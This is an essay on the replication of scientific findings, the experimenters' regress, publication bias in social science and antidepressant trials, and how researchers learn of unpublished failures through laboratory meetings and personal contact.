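Someone whose finding fails to replicate can always say that the replicators lacked the skill. This is sometimes true, as it was of the physicists whose TEA lasers didn't work, but a researcher can say the same when the finding is false.

In 1993 the psychologist Frances Rauscher and her colleagues reported that listening to Mozart temporarily improves people's scores on reasoning tests. Many other researchers tried the experiment and found no significant benefit. According to The New York Times (2026), Rauscher dismissed these failures, saying the other scientists were not good enough at running experiments. After years of searching, other scientists found little evidence that the effect exists.

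It took so long partly because of a problem that Collins named the experimenters' regress. A working TEA laser made the wall smoke, so it was obvious who had the skill. A disputed effect provides no such obvious test. We need a competent experiment to find out whether the effect is real, but we would like to judge competence by whether the experiment gave the right result, which we don't know until we know whether the effect is real. A believer can therefore blame every failure on incompetence, and a sceptic can blame every success on error, without contradicting the data.

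Collins concluded that scientists can escape this loop only through social processes, such as argument, reputation and trust. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans write that judgements about competence are the only way to choose between conflicting results in novel research. When a field reaches agreement, it settles which theory is right, which experiments to rely on and who has the skill, all at the same time.

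"The only way" seems too strong, because an experiment often has intermediate steps whose correct outcome nobody disputes. The cancer replicators could tell that too few of their cells carried the added gene without knowing whether the original paper's conclusion was true. Passing such a check is evidence of competence that doesn't depend on the disputed result. The evidence is incomplete, since a critic can always say that some further skill was needed, but a critic who has to keep inventing new skills has a weaker case than one who can point to a failed check.

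In one of the cancer project's replications, reviewers raised the skill defence only after seeing the result. The team was testing whether cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, are sensitive to a class of drugs, but could not get all of the original cell lines. Reviewers approved the protocol and raised no concern about the substitutes. When the replication found no statistically significant effect, reviewers argued that the different cell lines could explain it. They also objected to the timing of one experiment, although the original study had used the same design. The reviewers may have been right about the cells, and Errington and colleagues included that possibility in their discussion. But the team refused to call the result inconclusive on the basis of an objection that nobody had made beforehand.

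Some evidence from psychology points the other way. Before a large project replicated a set of published psychology studies, its researchers rated how much expertise each one would require. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* compares the results by expertise rating. For studies that needed moderate expertise or more, the replication effects clustered tightly around zero, with a few medium or large exceptions. Studies that needed little or no expertise did not show this pattern, even though the original effects were similar in both groups. The paper presents this as preliminary evidence that the replicators had departed from the original methods or conditions in ways that mattered.

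That is what we would expect if replicators lacked know-how, but also if difficult studies are more often wrong in the first place. The second explanation is plausible because a difficult study has more steps where a researcher can make a mistake and fewer people able to check it. The ratings cannot separate the two explanations. Many of the original authors had helped design the replications, which makes a simple lack of information a less likely cause, though advice on a design does not replace practice.

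### How replicators handle it now

Recent replicators try to have these arguments before they see the data. For *Replication After Collins* (2025), Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues followed 16 Dutch-funded replication studies in psychology and neighbouring fields. They interviewed the lead researchers and about 20 of their colleagues, and observed the work on six of the projects.

Most of these replicators expected to follow the original instructions but soon found they couldn't. One, called Celine in the study, thought the paper she was replicating was well reported, yet said her team could not have repeated the analysis at all without talking to the paper's authors. Newer protocols also had gaps. The manager of a laboratory that took part in several large replications had to ask the people who wrote the protocols for clarification, once in a video meeting.

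Some experimenters had to learn how to behave towards participants. In one study, a research assistant had to be strict and cold enough to make volunteers feel stressed, which she learned by copying her supervisor and practising. The supervisor also liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants, to learn what it felt like. In another study, the lead researcher watched recordings of earlier sessions and tried to reproduce the original experimenter's calm. Eye-tracking also took practice and, according to the researcher who taught it, "a feeling for it".

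To keep this from becoming an excuse later, many teams preregistered their replications. They wrote down in advance what they would do and what would count as success, and often asked the original authors or other experts to approve the plan. The negotiation Collins described still happened, but mostly beforehand. One original study reported that 98% of participants behaved as predicted. The replicators debated whether to require 75% or 50%, and chose 75% partly because they thought reviewers would find 50% too lenient.

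Preregistration did not end the arguments. In one multi-laboratory project, the results met the agreed criteria at most sites but not all. Some of the team decided afterwards that the criteria had been too strict and that the effect had replicated everywhere, while a colleague insisted on following the registered criteria. Other replicators ran unplanned analyses to see whether the original claim might hold under some special condition. One replicator who could not produce an effect still had no doubt that it was real, and said only that it was hard to show in a laboratory.

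There were also signs that some original results were artifacts of the original method. Celine and a colleague could reproduce the result for one of the original hypotheses with the old analysis, but not with a newer one that they considered better practice. Someone who had learned the old analysis would have kept getting the effect.

### Know-how that is wrong

If a laboratory believes in an effect that doesn't exist, its students will still learn a lot about how to produce it. They will hear that the volunteers have to be relaxed, or that a certain batch of cells works best, and they will remember the times this advice seemed to work. They learn it in the same way as sound advice, such as the advice about grease on a thread. The worm trials suggest how easily such beliefs could start. A researcher whose worms lived long in March and died early in April will probably find some difference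 in their own procedure, and may teach it to the next student.

A learner who misses this kind of know-how loses nothing, and may be better off. The failed replications of the Mozart effect were a better guide to the truth than the claim that the people who ran them lacked skill. A model trained on text that included the replications but not the shop talk would have been at no disadvantage in judging whether the effect was worth studying.

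It would still need the replications to be in the record and later papers to take them into account. Some of the Dutch replicators complained that other researchers kept citing the original study as fact after the replication results had contradicted it. A model that learns from how often people repeat a claim would learn the error from published papers, just as a student would learn it from a supervisor.

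A learner cannot know in advance which unwritten advice to ignore. Some of it matters, such as the number of cells to inject into a mouse, and someone who guesses that number may waste a year. For choosing an experiment, though, it would be more useful to know how often that sort of experiment fails to get started, and why. The cancer project recorded this, including the 12 experiments where the replicators could make none of the changes they needed, and published it where a person or a model can read it. The team was able to do this because they had committed to a public plan before they started, which few laboratories do for their ordinary work.

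## Studies that trace unpublished results

If a laboratory doesn't make its plan for a study public, it can drop a disappointing result and nobody outside will notice. For a long time, researchers could only look for signs of these missing results in published studies. For example, if small studies of a treatment report much larger effects than big ones, small studies that found weaker effects may have gone unpublished. But small and large studies can also report different effects for other reasons.

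A better method is to take a complete list of the studies people began, made before anyone knew the results, and find out what happened to each one. This works only where someone has kept such a list, as some funders and drug regulators do.

### Rosenthal's file drawer

Before anyone had much data of this kind, Rosenthal (1979), in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*, tried to set an upper limit on the damage unpublished results could do. He described an extreme case in which no effect is real, journals are filled with the 5% of studies that found something by chance, and the other 95% sit in file drawers. He could not know how many studies were in the drawers, so he asked how many unpublished null results it would take to overturn a published finding.

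The calculation uses each study's Z score, which is the size of the effect it found divided by the uncertainty in that estimate. If there is no real effect, a study has a 5% chance of a Z score above 1.645 in the predicted direction. To combine several studies, you add up their Z scores and divide by the square root of the number of studies. A hidden study with a Z score of zero adds nothing to the sum but increases the number of studies, so it lowers the combined score. Rosenthal's number, N, is how many such studies it would take to bring the combined score of k published studies down to 1.645. In the notation of Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, the formula comes to:

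N = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₖ)² ÷ 1.645² − k

If ten published studies each have a Z score of 2, the scores add up to 20, and 20² ÷ 1.645² is about 148. Subtracting the ten published studies leaves 138, so it would take about 138 hidden null results to make the finding statistically non-significant. Rosenthal suggested that publication bias is probably not a problem if this number is more than 5k + 10, where k is the number of published studies. Here that threshold is 60, so the finding looks safe by his rule.

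The formula's main weakness is its assumption that the hidden studies have an average Z score of zero. Scargle (2000) objected in *Publication Bias (The "File-Drawer Problem") in Scientific Inference* that a file drawer is by definition a biased sample. If there is no real effect and researchers publish only scores above 1.645, the unpublished scores average about −0.11, because the highest scores have been removed. Fragkos and colleagues describe an alternative formula by Iyengar and Greenhouse that allows for this bias. It reduces the answer in the example from 138 to 59, just under Rosenthal's threshold.

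Chance alone can produce ten published studies with Z scores of about 2. If researchers ran 200 studies of an effect that did not exist, about ten would score above 1.645, and those ten would average 2.06. Someone who applied Rosenthal's rule to them would conclude that the effect was real.

The formula also addresses only whether an effect differs from zero, and doesn't estimate how large the effect is once the missing studies are included. Nor does it show how many unpublished studies actually exist. Researchers have to look for those studies to find out.

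### Survey experiments from one programme

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) takes its list of studies from the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Researchers propose experiments that can run inside a survey, such as giving people different wordings of a question, and TESS runs the ones it accepts on representative samples of American adults. It has accepted about 23% of proposals since 2010 and requires samples large enough to detect an effect, so a null result is unlikely to mean that the study was poor or too small.

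The archive listed 249 experiments from 2002 to 2012. Franco and colleagues searched for a paper from each one and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found none. They learned both the result and what became of the experiment in 221 cases, excluding a few reported in book chapters. They called a result strong if the data supported all or most of the researchers' hypotheses, null if all or most of the hypotheses were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

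| What happened to the study | Null results (48) | Mixed results (82) | Strong results (91) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote it up | 65% | 12% | 4% |
| Someone wrote it up, but no journal published it | 15% | 39% | 34% |
| A journal published it | 21% | 49% | 62% |

A strong result was about three times as likely as a null result to appear in a journal. Nearly all of this difference arose before editors were involved. Researchers wrote up only 17 of the 48 null studies. Journals published 10 of those 17 (59%), compared with 64% of the strong studies that were written up. Franco and colleagues found no significant relationship between result and publication among the written-up studies. They cite earlier medical research that also mostly found little or no bias among editors, and found that many authors thought their null results weren't worth pursuing.

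Editors may still be partly responsible for null results going unpublished. The seventeen studies are a small sample, and they may have been the most interesting of the null results. Researchers may also have decided not to write up their results because they expected a rejection. Of 26 who explained in detail why they had not written up a null result, 15 thought it had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting themselves. Another nine had given it a lower priority and turned to other projects.

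The other two cases are more worrying. The TESS experiments "didn't work out", but the researchers later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. The literature on those two questions therefore includes the weaker study but omits the TESS experiment.

The classification relies on how researchers described their own results. Franco and colleagues did not reanalyse the data, partly because they often could not tell which comparisons a researcher had originally planned. Some of the strong results may therefore have been null results before researchers searched the data for stronger ones. Franco and colleagues report that their conclusions would hold even with unrealistically high rates of misclassification.

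Published papers also left out some of what researchers measured and tested. Franco and colleagues compared the questionnaires from a set of political science experiments with the resulting articles. The questionnaires measured an average of 8.7 outcomes, of which the articles mentioned 5.5. The articles also described an average of 2.6 experimental conditions, although the researchers had run 3.1. A reader who had a paper from every study would therefore still be missing some of the outcome data.

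### Antidepressant trials

Drug companies in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) any trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug. They must say in advance how they will collect and analyse the data, then submit the results, whatever they are. The FDA's reviews therefore show what the trials found under the analyses the companies originally planned.

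In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues, including Matthews and Rosenthal, compared these reviews with what journals had published about 74 trials of 12 approved antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that Turner and colleagues considered positive, and only three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

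In the 11 relabelled trials, the main outcome the company had named in advance showed no significant benefit. Nine of the papers omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favourable result.

The published trials also made the drugs look more effective than they were. The average advantage over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and a smaller but still positive 0.31 in the FDA's data on all the trials. In the FDA's data on only the published trials, it was 0.37. So roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration came from trials missing from the journals, and the remaining 0.04 from how the published papers presented their results.

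Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the trials or journals had rejected them. KFF Health News reported in *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* (2008) that, according to the editor of the journal that published their study, the journal had tried since 2002 to publish more negative results, and a third of the trials it published in 2003 were negative. The figure comes from the journal itself and covers only that journal, but it suggests that companies had somewhere to submit sound negative trials.

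From 2005, leading medical journals required trials to be publicly registered before they enrolled their first patient, and a 2007 US law required companies to report results. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%, up from 11% for the older drugs). The exaggeration of the benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05.

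Five of the eight negative trials that still went unpublished or appeared in misleading form were trials of one drug, vilazodone. The FDA had seven trials of the drug, but anyone who searched the journals would have found only the two positive ones.

In Turner and colleagues' list of trials, eight of the negative trials have a registry number, and journals reported six of those accurately. Journals accurately reported only one of the seven negative trials without a number. We would expect this difference if registration improves reporting, but five of those seven are vilazodone trials, so it could easily be due to one drug's history. According to the German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm (2022), the registration rule may have helped, but it remains unclear how far the improvement extends beyond antidepressants.

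### Deciding to publish before the results exist

In Registered Reports, the format that the cancer replicators used, the journal decides whether to publish a study before anyone has the results. A null result therefore doesn't prevent publication, as long as the researchers follow their plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 Registered Reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

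They consider reduced bias a plausible reason for the gap, but researchers may also choose the format to test claims they already doubt, such as old findings they suspect won't replicate. Unlike the studies of TESS and the FDA, this comparison does not follow the same group of studies from start to finish, so it cannot separate what researchers chose to test from what they chose to report. Still, an ordinary literature in which 96% of predictions come true is hard to believe, since it means either that psychologists almost never test an idea that might be wrong or that many of the wrong ones are missing.

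### What a reader of publications would infer

Suppose researchers run 1,000 studies, 500 with strong results and 500 with null results, and publish them at the rates Franco and colleagues found.

| | Strong results | Null results | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies run | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Studies published | 308 | 104 | 75% |

Ideas of this kind work half the time, but someone who had read only the 412 papers would conclude that they work three times out of four.

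The reader can correct this without seeing any of the missing studies if they know the ratio between the two publication rates, which here is about 2.95. The published papers contain 2.95 strong results for every null one. Dividing this by 2.95 gives one to one, so the true share of strong results is 50%. If a share p of published studies succeeded, and a success is r times as likely as a failure to be published, the true share of successes is p ÷ (p + r(1 − p)).

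A rough figure for r is much better than none. A reader who thought r was 2 would estimate a success rate of 60%, and one who thought it was 4 would estimate 42%. Both estimates are closer to the truth than 75%.

The method fails when papers misreport their results. For the older antidepressants, journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, so r is 2.5. Applying this to the 94% of published trials that looked positive gives a corrected figure of 86%, but the true figure was 51%. The formula corrects for unpublished trials, but not for the 11 non-positive trials that papers reported as positive.

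TESS also helps in judging the Registered Reports. If the true success rate in psychology were 44%, selection as strong as in TESS would raise the published rate to about 70%, far short of 96%. Selection alone would produce 96% only if successes were about 30 times as likely as failures to be published. Selection in ordinary psychology may well be stronger than in TESS, where researchers had competed for expensive data and had more reason to use it, but 30 times is a large ratio. It seems likely that researchers turned some null results into positive ones during analysis in ordinary papers, that Registered Reports test riskier ideas, or both.

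Research taste depends more on ranking kinds of ideas correctly than on knowing their overall success rate, and selective publication distorts the ranking less. Suppose one kind of idea works 70% of the time and another 30%. With selection as strong as in TESS, their published success rates would be 87% and 56%. Both are too high, but a reader would still prefer the kind that works more often. Franco and colleagues found that the link between result and publication did not vary with the discipline, the researcher's record or the date, which gives some hope that selection is roughly even across kinds of ideas.

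When positive results are favoured more strongly in some areas than in others, readers can misjudge which areas are more promising. A reader who compared a topic that psychologists study mainly through Registered Reports with one they study mainly through ordinary papers would think the second far more promising, even if ideas in both succeeded equally often. AI systems that learn from the literature face the same problem, and *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that they could make it worse by also favouring positive claims when they search and summarise.

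The correction cannot identify which ideas failed, either. In the example, 396 null results are missing, but knowing that number does not help someone who is about to repeat one of those studies. They would need at least a list of what people have tried. Such a list would also help them infer which studies failed, because at the TESS rates, about 94% of the studies that nobody wrote up would be null rather than strong. If a funder's archive includes a study from ten years ago that nobody ever wrote up, the study probably didn't work.

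### Is the record filling up?

For drug trials, this evidence is at least partly out of date, because null results now have more ways into the written record, as the newer antidepressants show. But trials are unusual in being subject to a regulator and a law. Franco and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the social sciences had no registration process comparable to the one for clinical trials. Turner and colleagues mention a study of papers in all disciplines that suggested reporting bias was increasing between 1990 and 2007.

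Registered Reports go further than registries because they lead to a published result, not just a record that a study began. The 71 that Scheel and colleagues found in psychology were a tiny part of the field's output. The format has spread since then, and Air Street Press reports that *Nature* now offers it in every field it covers. But the format is optional, so a researcher who wants to be able to drop a bad result can still submit an ordinary paper.

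The TESS figures suggest that preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for a journal, would do little to make null results visible. Preprints bypass editors, but the main obstacle was that researchers never wrote up most of their null results. If they had posted every manuscript they did write, readers would have seen 96% of the strong results but only 35% of the null ones. In the example of 1,000 studies, the success rate that a reader would infer would fall only from 75% to 73%.

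Theses may be a better source, since doctoral students usually have to write up even disappointing results. Researchers have used them for decades to look for missing results. But Franco and colleagues point out that theses and conference papers can differ from journal articles in quality as well as in results, and may not represent everything that goes unpublished.

Journals for negative results have had even less effect. The *Journal of Negative Results in Biomedicine* opened in 2002 and closed in 2017, after publishing around 200 papers, or about 13 a year. Its publisher said the journal had served its purpose because other journals now accepted null results. Air Street Press suggests instead that almost nobody wants to read such papers, or to write them when they don't count towards tenure.

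Support for publishing null results is easy to find among scientists, but it evidently doesn't lead them to write the papers. When the magazine The Scientist asked its readers about the subject, it printed 12 replies in *Does Publishing Negative Data Matter?*, and none argued against publishing. Several said it would save other people from repeating work that was bound to fail. A magazine's selection of replies is not a survey. A published null result mostly benefits other people, while its author gives up weeks that could have gone into a more promising project. Franco and colleagues suggest changing these incentives, either with high-status journals that welcome null results or with penalties from funders for researchers who never report what they found.

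Outsiders can find more null results than appear in the journals, however. Turner's team downloaded the reviews of the four newest drugs in the 2008 study from the FDA's website and got paper copies for the other eight from colleagues who had used freedom of information requests. When researchers gave no details of their experiments, Franco's team could read about some of them on the TESS website. Although these results were missing from the literature, they were in the written record, where a person or a machine searching in the right place could have found them.

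### Failures that were never on the list

Each of these studies counts only finished work. TESS paid a professional survey firm to run nearly all of its survey experiments, so they were unlikely to suffer the kind of breakdown that stopped many of the cancer replications. The rate at which social scientists abandon null results is therefore no guide to how many laboratory experiments never produce a result.

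The antidepressant studies start even later in the process. They cover only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, and only trials that companies meant to use in an application. If a company gave up on a compound after unpromising results, none of that work is in the 74 trials or the 30. The 51% success rate is far more accurate than the published 94%, but it is still the rate for approved drugs, so it is a poor guide to how often a new idea for an antidepressant works.

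Lists of funded studies also leave out proposals the funder rejected. TESS rejects more than three quarters of the proposals it receives, and its archive cannot show whether those experiments would have worked. This is another case of the selective labels problem, which following up every funded study more carefully would not solve. Registered Reports have a similar limit because, as Air Street Press points out, they fix one plan in advance but do not record which alternatives the researchers rejected or how their thinking changed.

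The cancer replication project completed only 50 of its 193 planned experiments. If an ordinary laboratory did the same and published every result, positive or null, a study of its unpublished results would find none and would miss the other 143 experiments.

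## What personal contact delivers to a researcher

People who work nearby may know about a failure that no funder or regulator has listed. Their knowledge helps another researcher choose better projects only if someone mentions the failure and the researcher remembers it when it matters. Few studies have looked directly at whether this happens, but a psychologist's recordings of laboratory meetings come close.

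### Recordings of laboratory meetings

In *How scientists think*, Kevin Dunbar describes a year he spent in four molecular biology laboratories at a major American university, all led by scientists with international reputations. He read grant proposals and draft papers, and interviewed scientists before and after they presented their work. His main source was the weekly laboratory meeting, where one member presents recent results to the whole group. He found that these meetings gave a fuller record than interviews, notebooks or papers, partly because scientists often could not remember the steps in an idea's development.

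*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 meetings from three molecular biology laboratories. The scientists presented 417 results from 165 experiments, and 223 of them (53%) contradicted the scientists' predictions.

An unexpected result may turn out to be a discovery rather than a failure. But people in these meetings see successes and failures together, so they can learn how often things work. This is hard to learn from journals that leave out many of the failures.

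The scientists first blamed the method for 196 of the 223 unexpected results, and their interviews suggest they did so largely because they knew how often methods go wrong.

The scientists often changed their first explanation. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and 84 recurred. They now blamed the method for only 33 of these and offered a theoretical explanation for the other 51. A visitor who heard about a result only at the first meeting might have left with an explanation that the scientists later dropped, such as an incubator set to the wrong temperature.

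Another 70 results did not recur when the laboratories followed them up, in some cases perhaps because the researchers had since changed the method. The laboratories never followed up the remaining 69, so even the people present learned only that something odd had happened once.

Groups spent much more time on unexpected findings than on expected ones. In four meetings of one laboratory, Dunbar counted 22 expected findings, 18 unexpected ones, and 30 from exploratory experiments where nobody had made a prediction. The group had about one exchange per expected finding (23 in total) and about ten per unexpected finding (176 in total).

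These discussions could also correct the presenter. In one talk, a postdoctoral researcher working on HIV drew 11 conclusions from his data, and his colleagues narrowed, extended, replaced or discarded seven of them. A student listening would hear reasons as well as results, including reasons the presenter had not thought of.

However, scientists ignored an unexpected result if it came early in a project and contradicted only a working assumption they had made to get the experiment running. Many technical failures and abandoned approaches probably fit that description. If so, the failures least likely to be published may also be the ones researchers hear least about in meetings.

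The meetings also give some idea of whether people draw on earlier experiments. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings. When an experiment went wrong, for instance, somebody might suggest borrowing a step from a similar one. In 40 of the analogies, the comparison was with the same organism. The speaker recalled a specific case in 31 of those 40, and 22 of those cases were earlier experiments from the same laboratory.

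Scientists made 57 comparisons with other organisms, and only six involved a specific case. They found 31 of the 57 by searching a computer database for genes with a similar sequence. For problems close to their own research they mostly relied on the laboratory's past work, and for more distant problems they often relied on a database that a machine can also search. They recalled 22 experiments from their own laboratories, but some of these may have succeeded or already been published, so at most 22 were unpublished failures.

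### Asking scientists where they learned things

Older studies asked scientists how they got their information. In *Planned and Unplanned Scientific Communication*, Menzel reported on interviews with biochemists, chemists and zoologists at one American university. According to Collins's summary of such work, scientists tend to say that they get technical information through informal and even unplanned channels.

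The interviews were not designed to measure what share of the scientists' information came this way. A contemporary notice, *Flow of Scientific Information*, describes them as a pilot study of 77 scientists, meant to formulate questions. The researchers paid special attention to accidental and little-understood channels, so a count of their examples would exaggerate how common those channels were.

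Someone choosing their next experiment mostly needs to know what is going on in a small area, and conversation could be quite good for that. According to the *Summary of Discussion* from a conference that considered Menzel's paper, a Dr Glass could not believe that casual conversation was a good way to find out everything that was going on, and he was surely right.

Garvey and Griffith (1968), in *Informal Channels of Communication In the Behavioral Sciences*, treated informal communication as a guide to how formal communication should be organised. In an earlier article, which Collins quotes, they called it inefficient and expensive for scientists to track down the source of some information and arrange to meet in person. Collins replied that they had misunderstood the point of meeting. A better-organised library won't replace the visit when a scientist needs to learn a skill.

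Collins also argued that questionnaires miss influences that people don't notice or have forgotten. He cited a theoretical physicist who said that, six months after hearing an idea, people forget who suggested it.

Collins doubted that questionnaires capture even the most important influences, because of the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on weak ties. Chains of close colleagues tend to lead back to the same group, so an idea from outside is more likely to arrive through a casual acquaintance, whom a respondent may not think to mention.

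This objection applies better to skills than to news of failures. In Collins's example, a pupil can say who taught him to solve equations, and even in which week, but naming the week when someone taught him to use symbols would make no sense. Hearing that a compound falls apart in air is more like learning to solve equations, because a person could report it as a separate fact if they remembered it. Dunbar's interviews suggest that they often wouldn't remember, since scientists he spoke to after a meeting rarely recalled the analogies people had made there.

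### When contact suddenly stops

Another way to learn what contact is worth is to study people who lose it. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. They compared 5,267 medical school faculty members who had written papers with these scientists to similar researchers whose eminent co-author had not died.

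After the scientist died, the collaborators' output, weighted by how often the journals they published in are cited, fell by about 8% and did not recover. Excluding papers written with the scientist, it fell by about 5%.

Most of the collaborators were not in the middle of a project with the scientist who died, and their last joint paper was nine years old on average. Output did not fall significantly more for close or recent collaborators, or for those whose co-author had links to the committees that award federal grants. But it fell by around 12% more for the quarter of collaborators whose topics overlapped most with the dead scientist's. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the collaborators had lost a source of ideas, although they could not rule out other explanations, such as the loss of the scientist's influence over journal editors.

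About one collaborator in eight worked at the same institution as the scientist who died. These collaborators appear to have lost slightly less than those elsewhere, and the margin of error allows for an extra loss of at most about 4%. If casual conversation were the main benefit, we would expect them to have lost more.

That result is hard to interpret, as Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge. An institution may try to make up for the death of a leading scientist, and a local colleague may lose an ally in the competition for laboratory space. Medical schools are also large, so two people at the same one may rarely meet.

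The study cannot separate the effect of hearing about failures from the other benefits of having a colleague. A colleague who says "we tried that, don't bother" may save someone months of work and so increase their output, but so may one who suggests a good experiment or puts in a word with an editor. We would expect the greater loss among people with overlapping topics if warnings matter, because a warning is useful only to someone who might make the same mistake, but we would also expect it if the scientists who died had mainly supplied good ideas.

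The study also covers faculty members, many of whom ran their own laboratories, but not the students and postdoctoral researchers who attended the weekly meetings. It therefore provides little evidence about what people learn inside a group.

In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans, with less than 48 hours' notice, as Hurricane Isaac approached. De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the cancellation and data on 29,142 papers to estimate the effect of presenting at the conference. Presenting a paper there raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

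The study mainly provides evidence about attention. Times Higher Education's *Tempest-tossed data show conferences’ impact*, which covers its early results, reports that papers gained 17 to 26 downloads in the 15 months after their authors presented them. The benefit went to newcomers and people from lower-tier institutions, presumably because a talk makes them better known. The data cannot separate interest in the paper from the author's growing reputation.

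Conferences also start collaborations. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* describes a second study, by de Leon, McQuillin and Raquel Campos, which estimated that the cancellation prevented 76 papers from being written.

Neither study measures what people told each other about failed work. Both could even count a useful warning as a loss. If someone at the conference learned that a planned project was hopeless and dropped it, the only visible effect would be one fewer paper.

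Meeting people may still matter for sharing news of failed experiments because it builds trust. Collins told Physics Today in 2021 that remote conferences work reasonably well among people who already know each other, but that scientists develop trust face to face in small groups. The surveys he was doing on this were small. Trust is especially important when someone reports that an experiment didn't work, because the listener needs to know whether the speaker is careful, and someone who has worked in the next office for five years probably knows that.

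### Who tells whom

Even in a tiny field, scientists may not know who else is working on their problem. Collins found seven British laboratories building TEA lasers in 1971. In eight of the 21 possible pairs, the laboratories had not heard of each other's work on the laser. None of the eight pairs included the defence laboratory, so they made up most of the 15 pairs among the other six laboratories.

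The defence laboratory could have given any of the others a complete list, but apparently none of them had made asking a priority. They arranged no new contacts after Collins told them the names. Later he deliberately told one laboratory about useful progress at another, but the first laboratory still did not get in touch.

Useful information mostly travelled between people who already had some connection. Of the 12 transfers Collins traced, six followed earlier exchanges about other subjects and five came through direct or indirect acquaintance. One of these contacts arose because a scientist had been best man at the wedding of someone in another department of the laboratory he wanted to learn from. Only one began with a letter to a laboratory where the writer had no connection, and that relationship was fragile at first.

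Rivalry helps explain why hosts answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing. One host said to Collins that he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". Scientists in small laboratories feared that larger ones would take their ideas and move faster. They had some reason to worry about competition, since one university had lost a grant application because its project was too similar to another's. Nearly every laboratory preferred to give information to people who had something to offer in return.

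Openness also took a lot of time. One of the laser's inventors said that requests for lectures and conference appearances had halted his development programme for a full year, and that he had travelled 86,000 miles.

Visitors were particularly unlikely to see failures. One scientist told Collins that big lasers work perhaps one day in five, so laboratories don't normally demonstrate them. Anyone invited to see a laser running would overestimate its reliability.

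Since 1971, email and preprints have presumably made it easier to find out who is working on what. But they do not remove the reasons for keeping quiet, and people cannot pass on failures they have forgotten. Jonathan Livny, a scientist at the Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre, told The New York Times in August 2026 that very skilled people at the bench "don't remember the 20 times they did something another way and it failed."

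Livny based his remark on experience, not measurement, and he has collaborated with a company that records laboratory work. But the remark fits what Dunbar found about scientists' memories. A scientist may forget a failure but keep the skill it taught them. A student could then copy the skill but would not hear what went wrong without it.

### How much could one person hear?

The meetings that Fugelsang and colleagues analysed averaged about 19 unexpected results each. At that rate, a group of ten people that holds 48 such meetings a year would get about 900 unexpected results, or 90 per person. If one in nine of these is a failure that never gets published but would be useful to another researcher, each person has about 10 such failures a year. The one in nine is a guess, and so are the table's assumptions about hearing and memory.

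| | Assumption | Failures over a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|
| The whole field produces | 5,000 people, 10 a year each | 2,000,000 |
| One scientist's group produces | 10 people, 10 a year each | 4,000 |
| The scientist hears about | Half of the group's failures | 2,000 |
| The scientist remembers | One in five of those | 400 |

On these assumptions, the scientist remembers one in 5,000 of the field's unpublished failures. This share doesn't depend on the guess about how many failures each person has, because doubling that guess would double every row. Even someone who heard and remembered everything that went wrong in their group would know of only one in 500.

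Friends outside the group help, but the scientist still remembers only a small fraction of failures. If 50 such friends each mention two failures a year, the scientist hears about another 4,000 over a career and remembers 800. That brings the total remembered to 1,200, or about one in 1,700.

Repetition could matter more. If ten groups on average make each mistake, the field has only 200,000 different failures, and the scientist might know about one in 170 of them, which is still well under 1%.

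To check whether anybody has tried a particular idea, a researcher needs a nearly complete list of attempts, which conversation can't provide. Estimating how often a kind of experiment works requires knowing about far fewer attempts. A random sample of 400 would give the success rate to within about five percentage points, however many attempts there had been in total.

Most of a scientist's experience comes from one group, with its own equipment, habits and superstitions, and it leaves out what rivals chose not to share. Because this experience is not a random sample, it may be a good guide to how often experiments work in that laboratory but a poor one elsewhere.

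This bias is partly an advantage, though, for deciding what that laboratory should do next. Suppose only 50 people in the field work on the scientist's particular problem and produce 500 unpublished failures a year, 100 of them in the scientist's own group. If the scientist hears of half the group's failures, that is a tenth of all the recent failures on the problem, compared with a thousandth for the field as a whole. These failures are recent enough to remember, and they involve the equipment that the next experiment will use.

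The scientist can also ask a colleague why something failed. The answer may be wrong, as many first explanations in the meetings Dunbar studied seem to have been, but the scientist can ask again after the follow-up work. Someone who finds a bare record of the failure years later usually can't ask the colleague about it.

Most of this advantage disappears when a scientist moves into a new specialty. They keep a general sense of how often experiments go wrong, but they can learn about specific failures only from published papers and perhaps a few acquaintances. That leaves them not much better informed than a model given the same papers. In their old group, they would still have knowledge that such a model lacks, at least about the past few years. Group members say much of it aloud at weekly meetings, which Dunbar was able to tape-record.

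## Machine-learning experiments that add failed results

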